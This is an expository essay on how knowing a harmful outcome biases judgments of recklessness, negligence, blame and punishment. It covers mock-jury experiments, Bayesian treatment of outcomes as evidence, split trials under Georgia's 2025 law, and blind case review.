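Cushman concluded that people use two processes. In one, they start with the harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start with the action and examine what the person believed and wanted. Judgments of wrongness rely almost entirely on the person's beliefs and desires, while blame and punishment also depend on who caused the harm.

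The two processes can compete, as Cushman showed with a story about a runner named Brown. Brown sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad because he is sure, wrongly, that the rival has a fatal allergy to them. The rival is unharmed in one version of the story. In the other, he dies because the salad happens to contain hazelnuts, which he really is allergic to. Brown does and intends the same thing in both versions, but 34.5% of participants would have given him no prison time when the rival died, compared with 19.5% when the rival lived. In a second sample, the figures were 45% and 16%.

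Cushman's explanation is that a death makes people look for its cause. Once they find that the hazelnuts caused it, some of them do not consider what Brown was trying to do. Knowing of a harm can therefore make people too lenient about a guilty state of mind as well as too harsh about an innocent one, though Cushman tested for the leniency with only one pair of stories.

Researchers disagree about whether the outcome affects judgments of blame more like judgments of wrongness or more like judgments of punishment. Cushman found that blame resembled punishment, but Kneer and Machery, and Kneer and Skoczeń, found it was closer to wrongness. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Cushman asked how much blame someone deserved, while the others asked how blameworthy the person was, and Kneer and Machery mention unpublished findings that the outcome affects answers about "blame"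 more. The outcome could therefore affect answers on two review forms to different degrees, even if their questions seem equivalent.

### Awareness of the risk

Recklessness depends on what the person knew, so on Cushman's account the outcome should have little effect on judgments of it. Kneer and Machery discuss a contrary proposal by Royzman and Kumar (2004), that people unconsciously project their own knowledge of the outcome onto the person they are judging. If so, people who hear that a child drowned should think the mother was more aware of the danger, which would lead directly to a finding of recklessness.

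Kneer and Machery tested this by asking participants how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with several statements about Anna.

| Statement | Average if the child drowned | Average if he was unharmed |
|---|---|---|
| She knew an accident would happen | 2.22 | 2.25 |
| She knew there was a high probability of an accident | 3.38 | 3.14 |
| She believed an accident would happen | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| She believed there was a high probability of an accident | 2.61 | 2.50 |
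| She should have believed there was a high probability of an accident | 5.72 | 5.18 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, with an effect size of 0.30. Participants thought the unlucky mother should have known more, but not that she actually did. This is better evidence than the flood experiment's, because the sample was more than three times as large and the researchers asked about awareness in four ways.

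The toymaker story gave a similar result. None of the four ratings of knowledge and belief differed significantly between the endings. But all four differences were in the same direction as the difference in negligence, with effect sizes of up to 0.21, so there may be a small effect that 254 participants were too few to confirm.

In the story about John and the intersection, the injury made almost no difference to ratings of recklessness (d = 0.05), but it raised ratings of negligence, blame and punishment. However, when Kneer and Skoczeń repeated the plain flood experiment with new participants, all the effects were larger than 0.45, including the one on recklessness, so the outcome evidently can affect awareness ratings.

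They may resist it better because the two questions require different reasoning. Participants deciding what Anna should have realised have to judge for themselves how dangerous it was to leave a toddler beside a bath, and knowing that he drowned makes it seem more dangerous. When they decide what she did realise, they have to consider what was in her mind when the phone rang, which the later drowning could not have affected.

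Another possible reason is that the stories left little to infer. Participants read that Anna believed her son would wait, that the toymaker believed the paint was safe and that Ms Russel believed there would be no flood. Jurors have to infer what the defendant believed, and if the defendant denies knowing about the danger, they do not have to accept the denial. Awareness may be much easier to misjudge in a real case than in these experiments.

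We can also learn little from the stories about people who plainly knew of a serious danger. Kneer and Skoczeń describe both of their stories as closer to negligence than recklessness, since Ms Russel and John each thought the risk was insubstantial when a reasonable person would have disagreed. A drunk driver who knows he has had too much and drives anyway is different, because people can agree that he was aware of the danger whether or not he hit anyone. They still have to decide how large the risk was and whether anything justified it.

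### Whether blame comes first

The psychologist Mark Alicke's view that people blame first and justify it afterwards could also explain the higher probability estimates. According to *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000), people spontaneously evaluate a harmful event, which leads them to review the evidence in a way that favours blame. *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, 2018) adds that people adjust their standards of evidence to support their initial view. On this account, a juror who hears that the child drowned wants to blame the mother, and then decides that anyone could have foreseen the death.

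Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, tested a related idea with a story about a driver who has an accident while speeding. Participants were more likely to name the driver as the main cause if he was speeding to hide a vial of cocaine rather than an anniversary present for his parents, although his motive had no bearing on how the accident happened. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, a review of research on moral judgment, report that people also attributed worse states of mind, including recklessness, to the driver with the cocaine.

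The experiment suggests that people will think someone was more reckless if they dislike them. But both drivers had the same accident, so the bad motive changed people's judgments. The experiment does not show that a bad outcome has the same effect.

Kneer and Machery found that harm affected judgments of wrongness when each participant read only one version, with effect sizes of 0.44 and 0.52 in two studies of the bath story and 0.36 for the toymaker. This weakens the objection by Kupfer and colleagues that accounts like Alicke's cannot easily explain why harm affects blame and punishment but not wrongness.

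The order of the questions doesn't show whether participants judged the probability before deciding whom to blame, either. Kneer and Skoczeń asked about probability first and punishment last, while Kneer and Machery asked for the moral judgments first. Both found that perceived probability helped to explain the effect of the outcome. But participants in both experiments knew the outcome before answering any questions, so they could already have decided whom to blame.

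The ratings of Anna's awareness seem to count against Alicke, but only weakly. Participants who wanted to condemn her could have said she knew her son was in danger, yet those who read about his death were hardly more likely to say so. Alicke could reply that the story made this difficult by describing what she believed, whereas participants were free to choose any probability.

Both accounts may be partly right. In the experiment with the expert witness, it is hard to explain the smaller effect on blame if probability is only an excuse, or the blame that remained if only probability and negligence matter. This fits Baron and Hershey's suggestion that the outcome affects evaluations both directly and through judged probability.

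### How the harm can still affect a finding of recklessness

Even jurors who correctly judge whether a defendant was aware of a risk can be influenced by the outcome when they estimate its size. Suppose Ms Russel thought there was a 5% chance of a flood. A juror who has heard about the deaths might estimate the chance at 20%. The juror rightly believes that she knew a flood was possible, but then concludes that she knowingly took a 20% risk. She thought she was taking a 5% risk, and the juror has not considered whether a risk of that size was substantial.

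The outcome can also make the risk seem harder to justify. Hindsight raises jurors' estimate of P in Hand's formula, the probability of the harm, and may also raise their estimate of L, its gravity. Before the flood, the main danger might have seemed to be ruined furniture, but afterwards it is hard to think of anything except the three deaths. Spending the money on kitchens might be reasonable given a 5% chance of ruined furniture, but seem outrageous given a 20% chance of deaths. L should reflect how serious a flood a careful farmer would have expected. The heart operation experiments also suggest that jurors who agreed on the odds would still judge the decision more harshly because people died.

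Finally, the harm can affect what jurors think the person must have realised. They usually have to infer this from circumstances, which often support more than one conclusion. Ms Russel's river had flooded two years earlier, and she had since taken precautions. A prosecutor could argue that she obviously knew about the danger, while her lawyer could argue that she had honestly stopped worrying because there had been no flood since. Jurors who know about the deaths may find the prosecutor more convincing, as Fischhoff's participants gave more weight to evidence that fitted the ending they had read. Kupfer and colleagues call this reasoning from outcome to state of mind "backwards inference".

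Jurors may also confuse recklessness with negligence. Kneer and Skoczeń cite *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen and colleagues, 2011) as evidence that lay people often struggle to tell the two apart. They also cite *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther and colleagues, 2014), which examines how people understand the legal terms for states of mind. Participants in Nobes and Martin's leaf-pile study likewise rated the reckless driver and the negligent driver much the same.

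This confusion makes the flood experiment harder to interpret. Some participants who agreed that Ms Russel "was aware" of a substantial risk may have meant that she ought to have been, in which case part of the 0.33 effect on recklessness is really an effect on negligence. In court, the same mistake could decide the verdict. A juror who thinks the flood was easy to foresee, and who treats "she should have known" as "she knew", can find Ms Russel reckless without any evidence that she was aware of a substantial risk.

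## When the outcome is fair evidence about the decision

A juror can be right to let a death influence the verdict. If nobody saw how a driver was driving before she hit someone, the collision is a reason to suspect that she was driving badly. But if a camera filmed the whole journey, the jurors can judge her driving from the film, and the collision adds nothing. The outcome is fair evidence about a decision when it reveals something about what the person did, or could have known, that the record does not.

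Baron and Hershey distinguish between what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows and what they both know. Only the judge knows the outcome, so it cannot have made the decision better or worse, but it can be a clue to something that only the decision-maker knew. They discuss a study by Mitchell and Kalb (1981), in which nurses read about another nurse's lapse, such as leaving a bed railing down. Learning that the patient had fallen out of bed affected how likely the nurses thought an accident had been and how responsible they held their colleague. This may have been hindsight bias, but it may also have been a sensible inference. Perhaps the patient who fell was drowsy or restless that night, and the nurse on duty could have noticed. Such clues are most useful when people have a motive to hide what they knew.

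### How much an accident adds

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 drivers are reckless and have a 10% chance of hurting someone, while the other 800 are careful and have a 1% chance. On average, 20 reckless drivers and 8 careful ones will hurt someone. If an investigator knows only that a driver hurt someone, the chance that the driver was reckless is 20 in 28, or about 71%, up from 20%. Of the 972 drivers who hurt nobody, 180 are reckless, so hurting nobody lowers the chance only to about 18.5%.

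Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after the harm = odds before × (chance of harm if reckless ÷ chance of harm if careful).

Before the outcome is known, the odds that the driver was reckless are 1 to 4. Harm is ten times as likely with a reckless driver as with a careful one, so a harmful outcome raises the odds to 10 to 4. A safe journey has a probability of 0.90 with a reckless driver and 0.99 with a careful one, so it multiplies the odds by only about 0.91. One good outcome is therefore poor evidence that somebody was careful.

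The starting odds matter as much as the multiplier. If only 2% of drivers were reckless, an accident would raise the probability that a driver was reckless to just 17%, and most drivers who hurt someone would still be careful ones. The starting figure must also describe drivers in general. If it comes from drivers who have already had accidents, an investigator who adjusts it for the accident counts the accident twice.

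Even a probability of 71% is far below the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. It would meet the civil standard, under which a claim usually succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true, but a court that ruled against all 28 drivers would be wrong about eight of them.

Suppose that a film and a blood test establish that the driver was sober, attentive and within the speed limit. The odds of recklessness are then zero, and they stay at zero when the accident multiplies them by ten. If the record is strong but leaves a 1% chance of recklessness, the accident raises that to about 9%. The outcome adds less evidence as the record improves, and it adds none once the judge knows both what the driver did and what information she had.

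An accident can also be evidence of danger without showing that the driver knew about it. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 drivers know their brakes are failing, another 100 should know but don't, and 800 have sound brakes. If the chance of harm is 10% with failing brakes, whether or not the driver knows about them, and 1% with sound brakes, then on average 10 drivers from the first group, 10 from the second and 8 from the third will hurt someone. After an accident, the chance that the brakes were failing is 71%, but the chance that the driver knew is only 36%. A driver whose brakes were failing is still as likely to have been negligent as reckless. If drivers who know about the problem drive more slowly, then among drivers with failing brakes, an accident is slight evidence that the driver did not know.

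### Courts that learn from the accident

Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, proposes that courts follow a similar rule and treat an outcome as relevant to the extent that it is more likely on one side's account of events than on the other's. She applies the rule to *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1988 Seventh Circuit case. A police officer had approached a car whose passenger fitted the description of a robber. The driver reached into his coat, and the officer shot him dead. The driver turned out to be unarmed.

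The majority held that the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because jurors must not know more than the officer did when he fired. The officer had described a "quick movement", as if towards a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this. The dissenting judges replied that the evidence could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. The dissenters had the better argument, since a man without a gun is less likely to move as though he is drawing one. The majority would have been right if a camera had clearly recorded the movement.

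Wittlin thinks courts should use such evidence more often, but she accepts that people can give it too much weight. She cites an experiment by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2009) in which administrative law judges considered a store that had detained an African American teenager. The judges were more likely to conclude that the store had improperly detained him because of his race if he turned out not to have stolen anything.

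An accident can be very strong evidence of negligence. *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, a draft paper by Pelled, gives the example of an oil refinery that has exploded. The other evidence suggests a 90% chance that the company took adequate care. The chance of an explosion is 0.1% with adequate care and 20% without it. Of 10,000 such companies, 9,000 would be careful and suffer 9 explosions, while 1,000 would be careless and suffer 200. The probability that this company was negligent is therefore 200 in 209, or about 96%.

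A correct inference can still produce a bad rule, because companies will anticipate it. In Pelled's model, a company spends an amount x on care, and the law requires x*. The court sees only an imprecise estimate of x, which can be wrong in either direction by up to a fraction σ of x*. The probability of an accident is x^−α, so a larger α means that precautions work better. A court that ignores the accident finds the company negligent if the estimate is below x*. If α = 1, a court that takes the accident into account does so whenever the estimate is below

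x* × √(1 + σ²).

With σ = 0.3, the company must appear to have spent about 4% more than the law requires. If α = 2, the figure is about 8%, because an accident is stronger evidence of carelessness when precautions work well.

Whether this improves safety depends on what companies would do otherwise. When precautions are not very effective, companies already spend too much on them to avoid a mistaken verdict, and the court's inference makes them spend even more. When precautions are very effective but courts have poor evidence about who took them, companies may spend too little because they might escape liability, so the inference helps.

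Pelled uses this to explain *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the kind of accident that negligence ordinarily causes, such as a car running off the road. The doctrine applies when there is little direct evidence about what the defendant did, which is also when the accident adds the most information. But the model assumes that courts know how unreliable their evidence is and adjust their estimates by exactly the right amount. It also covers only negligence and damages, not criminal recklessness.

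### Hedden's defence of hindsight

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that what psychologists call hindsight bias is often perfectly rational. He defines it as being more confident that the earlier evidence supported an event once you know the event happened. He gives two reasons why this can be rational.

One reason an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision is that outsiders rarely have all the evidence the decision-maker had. A long-serving railway employee has seen things that no short summary can convey to a juror. Since evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, a derailment is some reason to think that the employee's evidence pointed towards a derailment. The restless patient example involves the same kind of inference.

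The other reason applies even if the juror has all the evidence, because the juror may be unsure what probability it supports. In Hedden's example, you are calculating the risk of a rare cancer after exposure to a chemical, but you have forgotten part of a formula. One version gives a probability of 0.999 and the other gives 0.001, and you have no idea which is correct. If you then learn that an exposed person got the cancer, you should be almost certain that the data supported 0.999 all along.

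The same reasoning applies to ordinary risks. Suppose a juror thinks that the evidence before a flood supported a probability of either 5% or 15%, and considers the two equally likely. The average is 10%. A flood is three times as likely if the higher figure is right, so after a flood the juror should give that figure a 75% chance, and the average rises to 12.5%. In general, if the juror's average estimate is m and the standard deviation of their uncertainty is s, an event that happens justifies an increase of

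s² ÷ m.

In the drawbridge trial, the average estimate was about 9% in foresight and 13% in hindsight. By this formula, the four-point increase would be justified if a typical juror's uncertainty had a standard deviation of six points. The witnesses' evidence was vague enough to make that much uncertainty plausible. Nobody measured how uncertain the jurors were, so the difference in estimates does not prove that they made an error.

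One objection is that a perfect reasoner would know exactly what the evidence supports without needing the outcome. Hedden replies that even a perfect reasoner should allow that they might have made a mistake. In any case, jurors are not perfect reasoners, and adjusting for their fallibility is better than ignoring it.

His defence has a more serious problem, which is that a better estimate of the risk does not settle whether someone was at fault. Kneer and Machery point out that negligence depends on the probability at the time of the action. They argue that although it might be rational to give different probabilities after different outcomes, this does not make it rational to judge one person more negligent than the other. Hedden could answer that he is also talking about the evidence at the time, and that the outcome only helps the juror to interpret it. But the legal test is whether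 the city interpreted its evidence reasonably, not perfectly. A juror who needed a flood to see that the evidence supported 15% has good reason to think that a careful city could have missed it too.

The blog post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* extends the defence to people's memories of their own opinions. It argues that if you generally trust your judgment but are unsure how likely you thought an event was, learning that it happened is a reason to think you had expected it. A commenter objected that later information cannot change the earlier estimate. That is true, but the argument concerns someone who does not know what the estimate was, so it does not apply if the person wrote the estimate down.

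Hedden calls his defence partial because people may raise their estimates too far, or do so for irrelevant reasons, such as a need for closure or self-esteem. If they do neither, he warns, attempts to remove the effect of hindsight from trials could make verdicts less accurate.

### Experiments that leave little to infer

To test whether people rely too much on outcomes when judging decisions, an experiment has to remove the legitimate reasons for using them. Many studies have not done so. Zakay (1984) found that managers counted good outcomes among their criteria for evaluating other managers' decisions, which Baron and Hershey consider reasonable if the other managers knew things that their evaluators did not. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) later criticised research on the subject for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias.

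Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone commits this fallacy by reasoning that bad decisions lead to bad outcomes, this outcome was bad, and so the decision was bad. A probabilistic version can be partly valid. If bad decisions lead to harm more often than good ones do, harm makes it more likely than before that the decision was bad, but the decision may still be more likely good than bad, as in the example with 2% reckless drivers. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether doing so is a bias.

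Fischhoff's experiments rule out only one of Hedden's two reasons. His participants had the same account of the war in Nepal as the people whose estimates they were trying to match, so there was no hidden evidence to infer. But the participants could still be unsure what the account implied. Most of the endings they read were false, and someone who reasonably trusts a false report will draw a false conclusion from it. The results are therefore weaker evidence of irrationality than they first appear.

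Hedden's defence is much weaker for Baron and Hershey's roulette gambles, because no evidence was hidden and nobody had to work out the probability. Yet across the four pairs of cases in which someone gambled, students rated the decision 9.9 points higher on average when the gamble won than when it lost, on a scale from −30 to 30.

The medical experiment in which students learned that the physicians had no further relevant information is nearly as clean, with a gap of 2.9 points on the same scale. The gaps ranged from 3.5 to 5.0 points in an earlier experiment with similar cases but no such assurance. We would expect this difference if part of the usual effect is a fair inference about what the physician knew and part is bias. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used different students and some different cases, and the later one left out ratings from people who thought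 that outcomes should count.

Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, restates Hedden's argument as two principles and argues that psychologists often already recognise them and design their studies accordingly. He concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases. The gambles are strong evidence of outcome bias. Hindsight bias is harder to establish, because telling participants the probability removes their doubt about it but also most of the room for error. In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiment with the expert witness, ratings of the flood's objective probability barely differed between the two endings (d = 0.10). People who adjust their estimates only when they are uncertain would also give similar ratings for both endings.

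### Lucky and unlucky people side by side

Kneer and Skoczeń tested whether the outcome effect is a bias by showing people both endings at once. In their Experiment 2, 84 participants read about two farmers, Ms Russel and Ms Miller, who had made the same decision about flood protection. Only one of them suffered a flood. Each question mentioned both farmers, and participants rated one and then the other. Experiment 7 used the same design with a story about a man who speeds through an intersection to test his car. The table shows how many participants gave both people the same rating.

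| What participants rated | Flood | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Objective probability of harm | 79% | 72% |
| Subjective probability of harm | 80% | 78% |
| Recklessness | about 80% | 93% |
| Negligence | about 80% | 90% |
| Blame | over 60% | 86% |
| Punishment | 49% | 48% |

In the two probability figures for the flood, answers within five points of each other count as the same because participants used a slider that was hard to set precisely.

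In the flood story, the average difference in blame was still moderate (d = 0.49, compared with 0.70 when each person read one ending), but it came from a minority of participants. The effect size for punishment was 0.63, compared with 1.18 when each person read one ending.

Kneer and Skoczeń argue that a judgment is biased only relative to some standard, so they looked for the standard that people themselves accept. Most participants who saw both endings judged that the outcome should not affect ratings of probability, recklessness, negligence or blame. Kneer and Skoczeń therefore regard it as an error when people who saw only one ending let it affect those ratings. About half of the participants who saw both endings thought the outcome should affect punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the ordinary idea of deserved punishment includes the outcome, and that harsher punishment after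 harm is not in itself a bias. They add that the size of the increase may be biased, since the effect was nearly twice as large among people who saw only one ending.

This argument has a gap when it is applied to probability. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of a flood was equally likely to be 5% or 15%. Her estimate should be 12.5% if she hears only about a flood and 9.7% if she hears only about a dry season. If she hears about both farms and assumes that they faced the same risk, her estimate should be 12.3% for each. Rational readers would therefore also give different answers when they saw one ending and identical answers when they saw both. The gap affects blame as well, because much of the effect on blame came through perceived probability. The version with the expert witness is better evidence of a bias in blame, because probability ratings hardly differed there but blame ratings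 still did.

Another objection is that showing the cases together may prompt people to be consistent. Someone who has just given Ms Russel a 5 for blame may give Ms Miller a 5 to avoid looking arbitrary, whatever they really think. Baron and Hershey had a similar problem with students who repeated their earlier answers.

The punishment ratings count against this objection, since participants felt free to give different answers there. But they may have had a familiar justification for punishing harm more severely and none for blaming it more. Kneer and Machery also cite three earlier studies that did not have people compare two cases, but asked them directly whether luck should affect moral judgment in general. Between 63% and 90% said it should not. These answers are probably a good guide to the principles people endorse, though not to how they would judge a real case.

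A survey cannot settle what the law should do, because most participants could be wrong about blame, and the half who would punish both people equally could be right about punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń acknowledge that some biases might persist even in a side-by-side comparison.

### Compensation, crimes and punishment

Using the outcome is easiest to justify when deciding compensation. Once a court has found a defendant liable, it has to know how much damage occurred to compensate the victim. If two companies are equally negligent and one causes $10,000 of damage while the other causes $1 million, they owe different amounts because their victims lost different amounts. But when a contract fixes the damages in advance, the court may have to decide whether the figure was a reasonable forecast, and Wittlin notes that courts disagree about whether the actual loss is relevant to that.

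Criminal law also uses outcomes to decide which crime someone has committed. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessly putting others in danger of death or serious injury is reckless endangerment, a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year. If the same conduct kills someone, it is manslaughter, for which the original Code allowed up to ten years. Manslaughter is a result crime, meaning that the prosecution must prove a particular result, in this case a death. The reckless state of mind can be the same in both crimes.

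One practical argument for the heavier penalty is that courts often cannot tell how careful somebody was, and Baron and Hershey note that the severity of the harm is then a clue. They add that punishing serious harm more severely as a general rule might set clearer precedents, even when the court knows what the person knew.

Penalties for harm can also encourage care without anyone having to measure how careful people were. If a company must pay for all the damage it causes, a 10% risk of causing $1 million of damage has an expected cost of $100,000. Reducing the risk to 1% lowers that cost to $10,000. Outcome-based penalties in AI training rely on the same logic.

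Another argument is that a conviction for endangerment would not fully describe what a driver did if someone died, and the victim's family could reasonably object to it.

The main argument against punishing the person who killed more harshly is that the person who was lucky made the same choice, and neither controlled what followed. Nine extra years in prison is a lot to base on chance. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that people consider outcomes when they punish because punishment has practical purposes beyond moral assessment, such as deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation. But a reckless driver who hits nobody is as dangerous as one who kills, and needs reform as much. A court that already knows how both of them drove has no reason to treat them differently for the sake of incapacitation or rehabilitation.

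The remaining justification is deterrence, but a severe penalty that depends on bad luck may not deter people well. Most drunk drivers, for example, expect to get home safely. A smaller penalty for everyone caught driving drunk could deter them at least as much, and it would not depend on who happened to be on the pavement. Such a penalty is harder to apply to conduct that the police rarely detect unless it causes harm.

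The case for outcome-based punishment is therefore strongest when conduct is hard to observe and weakest when the record of it is complete. Even at its strongest, it is a reason to punish a reckless person more severely after a death, not to call someone reckless because a person died.

### Which questions may use the outcome

In a manslaughter trial, jurors must consider the death for some questions and disregard it for others. The same is true of an accident review that decides both who was at fault and what the victims should receive.

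| Question | Should the outcome count? |
|---|---|
| What did the person do, and what information did they have? | Yes, if the record leaves this in doubt. The judge should also consider how common careless conduct is and how much more often it causes harm. |
| How likely was harm, given what the person could have known? | Only as far as the judge is unsure what the evidence was or what it supported. Facts that nobody could have discovered beforehand do not count. |
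| Was the person aware of the risk? | Rarely. Harm is evidence of awareness only if people who know about the danger cause harm more often than people who don't. |
| Was the risk justifiable? | No, once the judge knows the odds, the stakes and the alternatives as they stood at the time. |
| How much compensation is due? | Yes, once the court has established liability. |
| Which crime was it? | Yes, for deciding whether the conduct caused a death or injury. No, for deciding whether the person was reckless. |
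| How severe should the punishment be? | People disagree. The law often says yes, but the reasons are weaker when the court has a full record of the conduct. |

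## Procedures that keep the outcome out of human judgment

The surest way to stop an outcome from influencing a judgment is to hide the outcome until the judgment is final. When that is impossible, it can help to get an independent estimate of the original risk or to show people how else events might have ended. Telling people to ignore the outcome has usually failed. Most of the evidence comes from mock trials and online experiments, and it is weaker for recklessness than for negligence or blame.

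### Split trials

A court can hide part of the outcome by splitting a trial in two, which lawyers call bifurcation. In the first phase, the jury hears only about the defendant's conduct and decides whether the defendant is liable. If it finds the defendant liable, it hears about the plaintiff's losses in a second phase and sets the damages. In an ordinary trial, jurors hear all the evidence before deciding either question. Greene (2021), in *Psychological issues in the civil trial*, describes experiments in which the severity of an injury influenced mock jurors' verdicts on liability, and the defendant's bad behaviour influenced the compensation they awarded.

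Earlier experiments found that defendants win more often in split trials. That could mean jurors in those trials are too lenient, so a proper test also needs people who judge the decision before anything has gone wrong. Matt Groebe describes such a test in The Jury Expert, using a version of Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge case. Some college students acted as council members before any flood. The others acted as jurors after a flood, but only some of them learned how badly it had damaged a bakery.

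| Who decided | Share who wanted an operator or found the town liable |
|---|---|
| Council members, before any flood | 41% |
| Jurors in a split trial | 54% |
| Jurors in an ordinary trial | 95% |

Splitting the trial removed about three quarters of the gap between the ordinary jurors and the council members. The remaining 13 points were not statistically significant, but a small experiment can easily miss a difference of that size, so Groebe goes too far in concluding that the split essentially eliminated hindsight bias. The three groups gave similar estimates of the flood's probability. The details of the damage therefore seem to have changed the verdicts directly, which is closer to outcome bias than to hindsight bias.

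The jurors in the split trial still knew that there had been a flood. Even if nobody had mentioned it, they could have guessed, because the bakery would not have sued without one. Jurors can infer from the trial itself that something went wrong, and so can the members of any inquiry that an organisation holds only after accidents.

Jurors can also imagine the details that the court leaves out. In a second experiment, Groebe gave every student the split trial. Beforehand, some read about a flood that did little damage, and others read about the disastrous floods in Nashville. Before giving a verdict, the first group wrote about the most likely damage to the bakery and the second wrote about the most severe. In the first group, 52% found the town liable, compared with 76% in the second. A lawyer who gets jurors to picture a catastrophe can therefore undo much of the benefit of splitting the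 trial.

Conklin (2022) points out in *I Knew It All Along* that the plaintiff may have to testify in the first phase, perhaps in a wheelchair or neck brace. Jurors may even blame the defendant for an injury unrelated to the case. Some witnesses have to testify twice, which raises costs for everyone.

Some trial consultants think split trials are unfair to plaintiffs because juries find fewer defendants liable and so consider damages less often. Groebe replied to one such critic that the extent of an injury should not affect a finding of negligence. He added that juries in split trials award higher damages when they do find the defendant liable, so a defendant who asks for a split trial also takes a risk.

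### Georgia's 2025 law

In April 2025 the US state of Georgia gave any party to a personal injury or wrongful death lawsuit the right to ask for a split trial. Under Senate Bill 68, a party can do this until the judge enters the pre-trial order, according to Alston & Bird (2025). The jury first decides who was at fault and in what proportion, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Georgia Tort Reform Laws Bring Significant Changes*. The same jury then sets the compensation and, if necessary, considers punitive damages in a third phase. In each phase, it may hear only evidence about the issue it is deciding.

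Courts must usually grant the request. Some supporters argued that large claims for damages could influence findings of liability, according to Kilpatrick's *Georgia Passes Tort Reform*. DLA Piper's *Georgia enacts sweeping tort reform and litigation funding laws* (2025) notes that most of the law's procedural changes took effect immediately and also applied to pending cases.

Courts can keep jurors from learning how much harm occurred, but can rarely hide that harm occurred. In a wrongful death or manslaughter trial, for example, jurors know from the start that someone died, because the claim or charge reveals it.

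It will be hard to tell from Georgia's verdicts whether split trials reduce bias, because the parties choose which cases to split. Groebe advises defence lawyers to ask for a split trial unless the evidence of liability is very strong. If they follow this advice, defendants will win split trials more often partly because the claims against them were weaker.

### Blind case review

A hospital or company that reviews its own decisions can hide more about the outcome from its reviewers than a court can. A coordinator who takes no part in the judging cuts off each record at the moment of the decision, and the reviewers rate the decision from what remains. The coordinator must remove anything written after the harm, including explanations from the people involved, who may have written them to defend themselves.

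Hiding the outcome is not enough if the reviewers know that the hospital reviews only deaths. If the hospital wants to examine 20 operations after which the patient died, the coordinator could mix in 60 similar operations that went well and tell the reviewers that the files include both. Each file then has a one in four chance of involving a death, and the reviewers have to judge the decision by the information in the file.

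The added cases must be about as difficult as the others. If they are all routine operations on healthy patients, the reviewers will soon recognise which patients died. The hospital must also pay for four times as many reviews, although the extra ones can uncover reckless decisions that happened to end well. No published experiment seems to have tested how well this mixing works. The case for it rests on evidence that knowing the outcome distorts reviews, such as the experiment in which anaesthetists judged the same care more harshly when the patient was permanently injured.

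Blind review also hides any legitimate evidence the outcome provides, which matters most when records are poor. A two-stage review can deal with this. Reviewers first record a rating without knowing the outcome. They then learn what happened and may change the rating only if they can name something the outcome revealed about what the person did or could have known. For example, they could change it if a patient's death from an allergy led them to check and find that nobody had asked about allergies, but not simply because the patient died.

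The same two stages could apply to records of what an AI system did, which are often more complete than records of human decisions.

### An independent estimate of the risk

When people know the outcome, an expert can still tell them how likely it was beforehand. Kneer and Skoczeń tested this with the version of Ms Russel's story in which an expert witness put the chance of a flood at 5%. All 169 participants read the expert's figure and one of the two endings. The table compares the size of the outcome effect in this experiment with its size in the first flood experiment, which had no expert.

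| What participants rated | No expert (d) | Expert said 5% (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective probability | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Subjective probability | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Recklessness | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.63 |

When participants had the expert's figure, they gave almost the same recklessness ratings whether or not anyone had died. The result for negligence is less certain, because with this many participants the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. The outcome's effects on blame and punishment fell by about half.

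More than half of the participants put the objective probability above 5% even after reading the expert's testimony. Kneer and Skoczeń take this as a sign that people struggle to judge probability after the event, and suggest that the procedure would work better if the figure were more prominent. Some participants may also have doubted the expert, as jurors are entitled to do.

The two columns come from separate experiments, so differences between the participants may explain part of the improvement. When Kneer and Skoczeń repeated the flood story without an expert, the effect on blame was 0.94 instead of 0.70, so such figures can vary considerably. They also tried an expert's estimate in the story about John, who speeds through an intersection. With the estimate, the outcome again had no significant effect on judgments of probability or negligence, but its effects on blame (from 0.52 to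 0.40) and punishment (from 1.45 to 1.12) fell less than in the flood story.

An expert's figure can show that the risk was 5%, but not whether Ms Russel knew that. An estimate she wrote down at the time would be better evidence of what she knew, so organisations have good reason to record such estimates before risky decisions.

#### Choosing the expert

If people follow an expert's probability estimate, they will probably follow a wrong one too. Kneer and Skoczeń therefore want courts to pay more attention to how experts are chosen. In the United States and Britain, each side usually presents its own experts, while in much of continental Europe the judge can decide whom to consult. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that testimony about probability should agree with the scientific consensus and not depend on an individual judge's opinion.

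Their participants heard only one expert, whom nobody challenged. In a real trial, the defendant's expert might put the chance of a flood at 5% and the plaintiff's expert at 30%. Jurors would have to decide whom to believe, and knowing that the flood happened could make 30% sound more plausible.

The experts usually know the outcome too. Conklin gives the example of a medical witness who looks at an old X-ray, knowing that a tumour was there, and concludes that the radiologist should have spotted it. But it is much easier to keep the outcome from one expert than from a jury. The court could send the expert several similar X-rays, including some from healthy patients, and ask which of them show a tumour. In Ms Russel's case, it could ask a hydrologist to estimate the flood risk from the river records and forecasts available before the harvest, without mentioning what happened later.

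#### When nobody can give a sound probability

Kneer and Skoczeń acknowledge that people often have to decide without being able to quantify the risk. The drawbridge in Duluth was new, so there was no record of how often it had caused a flood. An expert who gave a figure of 8% would have made the evidence seem much more precise than it was.

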